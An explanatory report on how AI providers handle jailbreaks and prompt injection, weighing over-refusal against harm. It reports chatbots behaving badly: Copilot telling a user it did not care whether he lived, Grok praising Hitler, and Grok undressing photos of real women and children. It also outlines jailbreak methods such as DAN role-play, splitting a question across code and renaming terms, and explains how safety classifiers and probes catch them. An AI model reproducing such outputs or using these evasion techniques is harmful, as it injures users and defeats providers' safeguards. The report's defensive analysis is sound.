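# How AI providers respond to deliberate prompt manipulation, and whether those responses restrict ordinary users

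## What is prompt manipulation, and what can a provider do about it?

Prompt manipulation is the deliberate wording of a prompt, the text a user sends to a chatbot, to make the chatbot produce something its provider meant to prevent. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. The user may want working malware, instructions for a weapon or sexual content that the provider's rules exclude, and sometimes only wants to see whether the rules can be bypassed. People began trading such prompts almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and providers have been countering them ever since. Some countermeasures affect only the person who wrote the prompt, while others change the product for everyone, including people who never manipulated a prompt.

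### The parts of a chatbot product

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some of the text it learned from is dangerous, so the provider trains the model a second time. People rate sample answers, and the provider adjusts the model towards the ones they rate highly. After this safety training, the model will usually decline a plain request for bomb-making instructions, though the underlying knowledge may well still be in the model.

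The provider, or a business building its own service on the model, then writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions in ordinary language. It comes before the user's message and describes the job, such as answering questions about personal finance. These instructions can conflict with what a user asks for, so OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks them, with the company's own hard rules above anything a developer or user writes. The model has to learn to follow that ranking, and nothing in how it is built guarantees that it will. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of these products' weaknesses to instructions and data reaching the model through one channel. The system prompt, user message and any attached documents arrive as a single run of text, so a well-chosen message can override what came before it.

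The provider places filters around the model to scan incoming prompts and outgoing answers, and these can block either. The outermost layer is the account system, which ties requests to a login so that the provider can look for patterns over weeks, cap someone's usage or cut them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, describes much the same layers from outside the companies. It rates them as good at preventing accidents but weaker against people who deliberately try to defeat them.

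These measures depend on the provider running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters, and there is no account to suspend.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and obtains output they are meant to block. The best-known early example was called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. The user pasted in a passage that asked the model to play a character free of the usual rules, then added the real question. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats DAN as the prime example of a universal jailbreak because the same passage worked with almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex.

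DAN was one of many jailbreak prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared over a year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites and in public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The five most effective succeeded about 95% of the time against OpenAI's two models at the time, and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released an updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts fell below a 10% success rate. OpenAI had evidently changed something, but it did not disclose what.

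The researchers next took the most effective prompts, which still worked 48% of the time, and reworded them slightly. Changing one word in a hundred raised the rate to 52%, one in twenty to 78%, and one in ten to 86%. Those models are long out of use, so the percentages are not a guide to current ones. The finding is still relevant to patching, though, because a defence that relies on recognising particular wording works only until somebody changes that wording.

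A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few blocked requests, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone attacking a company's network must get in, move around inside and avoid detection, and a jailbreak that helps with only one of these steps leaves the attacker to do the rest alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a third type, the minor jailbreak, which gets the model to do something probably harmless that the provider had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic has an interest in this category, since it classified every jailbreak then reported against its own model as minor. Still, the category is real, and a headline saying someone has "jailbroken" a model could refer to any of the three types.

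No provider can expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. According to CNAS, this is because a model learns which requests to refuse from a finite set of examples, so it only approximates the intended rule, and attackers can search for harmful requests it fails to refuse.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the same single channel, but the user is the target. An outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a document. A user might ask an assistant to sort email, and one message might contain text telling the assistant to send private details elsewhere. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing in which the assistant is deceived. NIST notes that the attack often harms the model's user.

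The term "prompt injection" is used inconsistently. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined it in September 2022, applied it to any system that combines trusted instructions with untrusted input, which can include a user's own jailbreak. NIST calls prompt injection "direct" when the user is the attacker and "indirect" when a third party is. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for instructions in outside content that aim at something the user did not ask for. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding whom to restrict, because suspending the account through which such an injection arrived would punish the victim. The sensible remedies are to limit what an assistant can access and to make it ask before it acts, though both make the assistant less convenient for the user they protect.

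### One wording, many senders

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a hypothetical example in which 1,000 people send a chatbot the same message asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt somebody, but most are probably curious or want to clean safely. Since the model receives identical words from all of them, its reply works as a policy for the whole group. Anthropic says the model should help in this case, because the information is easy to find, useful to know, and of little help to someone planning harm. A request for detailed instructions for making the gas at home calls for more reluctance, because its wording is closer to the harmful use.

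The same reasoning can lead to very different decisions when the stakes change. Anthropic says some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others are fine to carry out even if most senders mean ill, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. So a provider has to judge how harmful the worst use of an answer could be, how valuable the answer is to the other senders, and roughly how many senders are malicious, none of which it can learn by reading the prompt more closely.

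This problem is most serious in cybersecurity, because much of the field is dual use, meaning that the same skills serve attack and defence. A request for help breaking into a computer system might come from a criminal, a penetration tester whom a company pays to find weaknesses by attacking its systems, a journalist checking whether the chatbot will comply, a curious student, or someone who wanted something else and phrased it oddly. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and under what authorization. The text of a request doesn't establish either fact. Users can assert both, but the model usually cannot check, and claiming a respectable profession is itself a common way to attempt a jailbreak.

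Context sometimes shows whether a request is harmful. For example, asking how to whittle a knife is harmless unless the user also says they intend to stab someone with it.

Anyone who pasted in the DAN passage was manipulating the model on purpose, but even a jailbreak this clear doesn't show why. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. These figures suggest that people who dabble in jailbreaks far outnumber those who persist, though they don't show motive, since a persistent account may belong to a researcher and a one-time account to a criminal.

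Any rule about what to block will therefore make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that gets blocked, as when a filter stops the person with the bathroom to clean from learning which products to keep apart. If a would-be poisoner asks in the same innocent tone and gets help, the filter has let through a harmful request, which is a false negative. For a given filter, reducing one kind of mistake means accepting more of the other. Providers often choose to err towards blocking, and Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose. Declining too many harmless requests is called over-refusal, and the companies acknowledge that it has drawbacks. Anthropic tells its models that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one.

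### From fixing one prompt to withdrawing the product

When a provider learns of a working jailbreak, it can at minimum block that prompt and its close copies. This takes staff time, but ordinary users lose nothing because hardly any of them would send that text. The fix may not last long, though, since the prompts of 2023 needed little rewording to work again.

A provider can also retrain the model itself. In adversarial training, developers collect or create jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it and attackers keep producing new ones. The provider pays for the computing. Retraining can also affect users if the model starts declining innocent requests that resemble the jailbreaks.

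Tightening a filter is quicker, but it places more of the burden on users who had no part in the manipulation. In June 2026, Anthropic tightened the filter for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong abilities in finding software flaws, after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers whose requests are flagged still get an answer, because Anthropic sends those requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

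A provider can act against a user's account by warning the user, limiting what the account can do or closing it. These measures directly affect only that user. If the provider has correctly identified an abuser, other users lose only the privacy they had already given up to monitoring. If it closes an account by mistake, an innocent customer loses the service altogether, which is a much heavier penalty than one blocked question. People who test AI systems for weaknesses are particularly exposed to such mistakes because their work looks like an attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this kind of enforcement can hinder useful safety research.

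A ban has little effect if the banned user can quickly open a new account. NIST suggests that checking the identity of users or organisations may make enforcement more effective. These checks burden everyone who has to produce documents, especially people who cannot produce them or have good reason to stay anonymous. Unlike most measures on this list, identity checks can also loosen restrictions. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to keep blocking penetration testing until the company has better ways of giving access only to people it knows are acting in good faith.

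The provider can also remove or limit a feature. NIST's examples include removing adjustable settings that make some attacks easier and limiting how many queries a user can send. NIST acknowledges that such limits can interfere with good uses. They also apply to every user of the feature, including those not suspected of anything.

Withdrawing the product is the last resort, because everyone who relied on it loses access and the provider loses business. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it and the company found it could not reliably check nationality on the spot. A provider that cannot tell its users apart has few ways to restrict only some of them.

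Blocking particular requests or closing particular accounts is a targeted restriction. Removing a feature or withdrawing a model is a product-wide restriction, because it applies to every user. How many people a restriction affects says little about how much each of them loses. A mistaken ban affects one person and can be ruinous for them, while a cap on daily queries affects everyone and may bother almost no one. Filters are formally targeted, since they stop only the requests they flag, but Fable 5's filter blocks most of a penetration tester's work, which affects that user almost as much as withdrawing the product would.

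## What do providers say and do when a manipulated output becomes public?

In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to bait Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft took Tay down and apologised, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In the best-known incidents since then, providers have mostly kept the product running and added filters or limits, and have often blamed the user's prompt, at least in part.

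To judge whether a provider's response is fair, a reader needs to know what the chatbot produced, whether the user manipulated it, what the provider said, and what changed for other users. Manipulation is usually the hardest to establish, because a screenshot rarely shows the whole conversation and providers seldom publish what they found in their logs.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of testers try a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. In long conversations the chatbot gave personal and peculiar answers and referred to itself as Sydney, an early code name for the product. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, found his conversation so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

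Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, traced the chatbot's odd replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which a user could prompt or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested that very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company added that producing the unintended tone took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it. Although Microsoft mentioned provocation, its explanation did not depend on it, because both causes were weaknesses of the model that a user could trigger by accident.

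Microsoft then limited every tester to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one answer. When it announced the cap, Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Fifty messages is 25 turns, so the 1% figure leaves out conversations of six to 24 turns, which the new limit also cut short. The cap was also well below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen the trouble begin.

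Testers asked for longer conversations, so Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and promised further increases. It kept raising them over the next few months, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* put the daily limit by then at 300. The cap inconvenienced people who had not provoked the chatbot, but they could see it and complain about it, and Microsoft could loosen it gradually. Users have a much harder time challenging a filter that quietly refuses certain subjects.

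### Copilot and the disputed prompt

*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes an exchange a year later with the same chatbot, now called Copilot. A Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked it to leave out emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used emojis three more times and told the user it did not care whether they lived or died.

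Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should "just end it all" and told it to answer from the heart instead of searching the internet, according to Windows Report's *Is Copilot not yet refined?*. Copilot first answered that he had a lot to live for. Later in the same reply, it suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for and was not a worthy person, and it added a devil emoji.

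Microsoft investigated and said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block "these types of prompts". It said the behaviour was limited to a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". Davalos and Bass called the alleged manipulation "prompt injection", but no outside material was involved, so Microsoft was alleging a jailbreak.

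Fraser denied it, telling Bloomberg there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had done, and he published the whole conversation, which let others check. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* found some support for Microsoft. At one point Fraser sent more than two dozen questions in a single message, apparently to confuse the chatbot, and another message implied that Copilot had already identified itself as the Joker, a character he had never asked about. BTW Media also reports that he was deliberately testing Copilot's limits.

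However, Gizmodo found that Copilot had misbehaved from the start. Fraser began by asking it to avoid emojis because they gave him panic attacks. It used them in all six of its replies and told him in one that it found his phobia hilarious. Whatever Fraser's motive, someone who really has panic attacks could make the same request, which involves no role-play, false authority or disguised question. Gizmodo points out that chatbots commonly have trouble following instructions *not* to do something, which would explain the first emoji but not the cruel replies that followed.

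Other people who used the same prompt as Fraser got comparable results, though not every time. Digital Trends reports that Copilot called itself the most evil AI in the world in one Reddit user's chat and professed love in another's. The site's journalist got milder replies in some attempts. When he changed the wording to say that emojis caused him "great distress", Copilot still used them but was more apologetic.

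Microsoft's statement mixed a claim about intent with a claim about frequency. The company had grounds for the claim about intent because Fraser was probing the system, although "bypass" is a strong word for what he typed. The claim about frequency needed separate evidence, since a tester triggering a reply on purpose doesn't establish that nobody else will trigger it by accident. Microsoft published no figures on how often that happened.

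Microsoft had a better case against a different Copilot prompt that circulated around the same time. Users pasted in a passage telling the chatbot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required them to worship it. Copilot then demanded worship. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona* reports that Microsoft called this "an exploit, not a feature". The passage supplied both the character and its demands, so the result reveals very little about how Copilot would respond to an ordinary request, such as help with a spreadsheet.

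It is unclear how the fix after Fraser's chat affected other users, because Microsoft did not disclose which prompts it had started to block. A filter built to stop people from baiting Copilot about suicide risked also blocking people who were suicidal. Copilot's current rule applies to both groups. Microsoft (2026) explains in the product's transparency note that when a classifier detects language suggesting suicidal intent, Copilot exits the conversation and shows crisis resources, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States. This protects a distressed person from a reply like the one Fraser got, but it also ends the conversation for someone who mainly wanted to talk.

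### Copilot Designer and the car accident

Microsoft could not as easily blame trickery for the harmful images that Shane Jones got from Copilot Designer, its image generator. Jones, a software engineering lead at the company, had no part in developing the tool but tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He reported that the prompt "car accident", with nothing added, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman among the wreckage. O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024) quotes his letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in which he called harmful additions to a "benign request" one of the most concerning risks of the product. GZERO Media notes that the broadcaster CNBC replicated his results, which included images of teenagers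 with assault rifles and of demons alongside terms from the abortion debate.

Jones had tried quieter routes first. He told Microsoft in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the tool was built on. He then published an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, but he said Microsoft's lawyers made him delete it. He wrote to US senators in January and to the FTC and Microsoft's board in March, asking that Microsoft take the tool off the market until it was safer. Microsoft thanked him for his testing and said it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels.

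Jones said that people who made images through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful results, even though both products used DALL-E 3, because OpenAI had added different safeguards. If similar requests produced acceptable images in one product but not the other, the companies were responsible for the difference, which weakens the idea that users were to blame.

Within days of the FTC letter, Microsoft blocked several terms, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang reference to cannabis. Stuff tried those prompts and confirmed they no longer worked. Copilot also began to warn people that further policy violations "may lead to automatic suspension", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. It now refused a request for a picture of a pro-choice person and acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks safe content by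 mistake.

After the change, CNBC asked for an "automobile accident" and still got women in revealing clothes sitting on wrecked cars. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* found that Copilot refused "automobile accident" by itself but produced several pictures, without the women, for "can you generate an image of an automobile accident". Blocking particular words had stopped campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate from making posters, but had not fixed the problem Jones put first in his complaint.

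The threat of suspension also fitted this case badly, because it warns users about their conduct when the fault was in what the tool added to their requests. Microsoft's general position, in *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers*, is that "a small subset of people may attempt to misuse these powerful tools". The Decoder mentions one such person, the artist Josh McDuffie, who used specially worded prompts to get past Copilot Designer's safeguards and make pictures of well-known politicians' mutilated heads. He said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. A warning might still deter someone like him, but it does not help the person who typed "car accident".

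Google had recently imposed a broader restriction after a different failure, in which its Gemini chatbot drew people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. The company temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. This affected every user, including those who weren't requesting military images, but Google did not attribute the failure to user misconduct.

### Grok and the praise of Hitler

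Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic comments about a person it wrongly identified as "Cindy Steinberg". A user then asked which 20th-century historical figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to CBS News.

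Grok had already commented on the surname before someone asked it the question about a historical figure. That question was certainly leading, and whoever asked it may have guessed the answer, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the claim that Grok was manipulated "easily falsified" in a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

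Another, more obvious cause was that xAI had changed Grok's public system prompt over the preceding weekend to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence in such instructions can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

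Later that week xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation. An update late on 7 July had brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company removed pieces of the instructions one at a time to see which caused the behaviour. The causes included lines telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should match the tone of a post and keep its reply engaging. These lines made Grok echo any extremism already in a thread.

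Musk's remark was therefore half right. Grok did follow its users too readily, but xAI had instructed it to. The company's explanation is unusually specific, giving the time of the change, how long it lasted and which lines were responsible. However, xAI was explaining its own conduct, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the live system.

In line with its diagnosis, xAI paused Grok's replies, deleted posts, removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Ordinary users briefly lost Grok's public replies, but the main repair, removing the old instructions, took away nothing they would have wanted. If xAI had stopped at Musk's first explanation, the natural response would have been to filter users' questions and leave the faulty instructions in place.

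### Grok and the edited photographs

Six months later Grok caused far more serious harm, and hardly anyone had to manipulate it. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users posted photographs of real women and children and asked Grok to undress them. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that requests as simple as "remove her clothes" were enough. In 24 hours of posts from Grok's account on X, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, about 85% of all the images it generated. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures and includes accounts from victims who said X had ignored their complaints.

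Children were among the victims. The Paris organisation AI Forensics analysed over 20,000 of Grok's images and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing, about 2% of whom appeared to be minors. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on X.

X's first public response was to warn users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January statement from X's safety account that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences. Musk likened such use to uploading illegal material. Holding users responsible is reasonable, since a person who asks for a naked picture of a classmate has done something wrong whether or not the software complies. But punishing that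 person afterwards doesn't prevent the picture from being made, and in this case Grok also published the images.

On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, whose payment details would in theory make abusers easier to identify. The British prime minister's spokesperson objected that people could still make unlawful images if they paid, Nolan reports. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures users had altered, said many of the accounts that targeted her were already verified. The standalone Grok app still made images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The restriction removed the feature for all non-paying users of X, including those who made harmless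 pictures, while a determined abuser could pay or switch apps.

Five days later X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for paying and non-paying users alike, and that it would block the generation of such pictures wherever they were illegal. As announced, this restriction was much better designed than the subscription rule, because it targeted the harm itself, applied to every account and barely affected people with innocent requests. However, The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that several reports had found the editing still possible, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform.

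Governments rejected the idea that badly behaved users were the problem. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later, cutting off everyone in both countries, whatever they used it for. California's attorney general and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened investigations. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok.

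These inquiries have moved slowly, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. She thinks the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks, should already have helped prevent the scandal.

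### Who answers for an output that the user asked for?

Musk's comparison with uploading also matters legally. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for user-created content. If a chatbot's picture counts as the user's content, the provider has a strong defence. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Nolan that liability for AI-generated images is unclear because "it is the platform itself" that generates them at scale. She thought laws against child sexual abuse material posed the greatest legal risk to the company.

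Providers had already made a similar argument in copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use, including prompts that contained parts of the articles. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

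How much the prompting matters depends on what the newspaper has to prove. If the complaint is that readers use ChatGPT instead of buying a subscription, OpenAI's objection to the prompts is a good one, because few readers would go to such trouble, and anyone who can paste in half an article already has access to it. The prompting matters much less if the complaint is that OpenAI copied the articles. Given an article's first paragraphs, the model could reproduce the next several hundred words exactly only if it had retained them from training or could look them up. In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, declined to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users. A judge at that stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the decision did not settle whether the prompts were deceptive.

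A German court went further in November 2025 and held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that the user who prompted an output was responsible for it. The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics and because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them. The court also treated the lyrics held inside the models as copies. OpenAI could still appeal.

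The Munich court gave weight to how simple the prompts were, so providers can still argue that an elaborate jailbreak is different. The ruling also concerns copyright, and a court hearing a case about a suicidal user or an altered photograph would apply other law. Still, the ruling weakens the broad claim that whoever writes the prompt is the author of the output.

### When is an incident unrepresentative?

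Providers can fairly object that a screenshot may be unrepresentative, meaning that other users are unlikely to see anything similar. A popular chatbot holds an enormous number of conversations, people share the most shocking ones, and some of them worked hard to get a shocking result. Whether an incident is representative can be judged partly by how much effort it took and whether ordinary wording gives the same result. Rarity should be less reassuring when the output is worse.

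The effort that matters is how hard it is for the next person to get the same output. Somebody may spend weeks finding a jailbreak that everyone else can paste in within seconds, as happened with DAN. The SupremacyAGI prompt was equally easy to copy, but a user had to find it and choose to send it, so nobody would meet that persona by accident. Bing's strange behavior took many questions to trigger, but a talkative user could trigger it without trying.

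Testing ordinary wording means starting new conversations, asking for the same thing in several natural ways and counting the results. One attempt is not enough, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even 300 attempts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A journalist who can't reproduce a reply in an afternoon therefore hasn't shown that it was a fluke. Reproducing it twice would show that it wasn't unique, but it could still be rare. Jones's prompt was about as plain as possible and CNBC got similar results, so by this standard his evidence was much stronger than Fraser's.

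Even a rare output can justify restrictions if it is severe. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month with distressed people and encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000. Ten people a month would get that reply. The provider could truthfully call the behaviour extremely rare and still have good reason to restrict the whole subject until it had a fix. Rude jokes at the same rate would justify very little restriction. Severity can also matter more than how much effort a jailbreak takes. Some providers use formal severity scales to grade jailbreaks that produce help with cyberattacks or weapons, since one skilled attacker may be enough to cause serious damage.

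Outsiders can test prompts and judge how severe an output is, but only the provider can count how often similar outputs occur across all its users. To prove that an incident was unrepresentative, the provider would need to report how many conversations it searched, how many contained similar output and how many of those began with an ordinary request. It could do this without publishing the prompt for others to copy. Microsoft released some usage figures when it capped the length of Bing's conversations in 2023, but its statement about Copilot a year later referred only to "a small number of prompts".

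## How do providers detect manipulative prompts?

To restrict harmful requests without restricting everyone, a provider must be able to recognise them. Blocking particular words works badly, as Microsoft found with Copilot Designer, so large providers now check a request in several ways. The model itself may refuse. Separate classifiers score the prompt and the answer, and others monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes. Later, the provider can look for patterns across a user's conversations.

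Providers need several checks because any single one can miss a disguised request. Suppose a user wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical and hides the question in a computer program, with each word in a different function and ordinary code in between. The user then asks the chatbot to join the words and answer the question, with a pair of brackets between every two letters of the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that attackers got past the company's earlier filters with prompts of this kind.

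### One disguised request, four checks

The model receives the whole prompt and has to piece the question together before it can answer. A well-trained model may recognise the subject at that point and decline. This check needs no extra software, but it relies on the same model the attacker is manipulating. A prompt that gets the model to treat the task as a coding puzzle can make it less likely to refuse.

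A safety classifier runs separately from the main model, so a trick that works on the model may not work on the classifier. However, the classifier can score only the text that the provider gives it, which is a program with a few odd words in it if it gets the prompt alone, or a long string of letters and brackets if it gets the answer alone.

Activation classifiers, or probes, are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The model has to decode a hidden question to answer it, so its activations may reflect the real subject even when the prompt and answer both disguise it.

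None of this shows what the user did the day before. They might have sent 40 versions of the same program, 39 of which the filters stopped. A record of the whole account would show that, but the user might already have an answer to the remaining version by the time anyone analysed the record.

### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers, after the written rules it uses to train them. These rules are separate from *Claude's Constitution*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds the filters.

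The researchers begin by listing what the filter should allow and what it should block. In their chemical weapons example, it should allow explanations of school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but block help with purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in larger amounts. The allowed subjects are included to limit over-refusal, since a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

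Next, they use a language model without the usual refusal training to write requests and answers in every category. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and adding known jailbreaks to them, and they have a model invent new attacks. They also include harmless questions from outside contractors. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

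The researchers use all this to train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. Classifying answers is harder because chatbots display them as they write them. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises it by −log(*p*) at each token if the full answer was harmful, and by −log(1 − *p*) if it was harmless. This penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones and teaches the classifier to recognise harmful answers early.

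The prompt classifier can block a request before the model answers. If the request gets through, the answer classifier scores the answer as the model generates it and stops it once the score passes a set threshold. It cannot remove text already on the user's screen. During testing, a software fault let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype had a high refusal rate, though, so the team trained a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. That version refused over 95% of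 jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

The practical version of the filter refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and needed 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested a different version, although the two sets of results are often quoted together. The study therefore didn't show that a single version could both withstand those attackers and refuse so few ordinary requests.

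### Why the prompt and answer belong together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split up a question, as in the computer program above, or have the model disguise its answer. Some told the model to refer to chemical ingredients as food flavourings, so a classifier given only the answer would be scoring something like a recipe.

Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. One attack lowered its score to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive inaccurate instructions. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the model's performance less.

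One solution is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the answer, as the model writes it, together with the prompt. If a prompt tells the model to say "food flavouring" in place of another term, the classifier scores the answer alongside that instruction, so the substitution is much easier to spot. Questions split into pieces also tend to become recognisable once the model starts putting them back together.

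The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, although two is a small number to base a rate on. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

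### Using a cheap check to ration an expensive one

Very few requests to a chatbot concern weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. The system Anthropic designed for production uses a probe to select which exchanges to examine further.

The probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

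A single token can score high by chance, so the researchers average the scores of neighbouring tokens to find a sustained signal. They also train the probe so that it can rate the beginning of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later turns harmful. Otherwise, training would push up the scores of harmless openings because of what came later.

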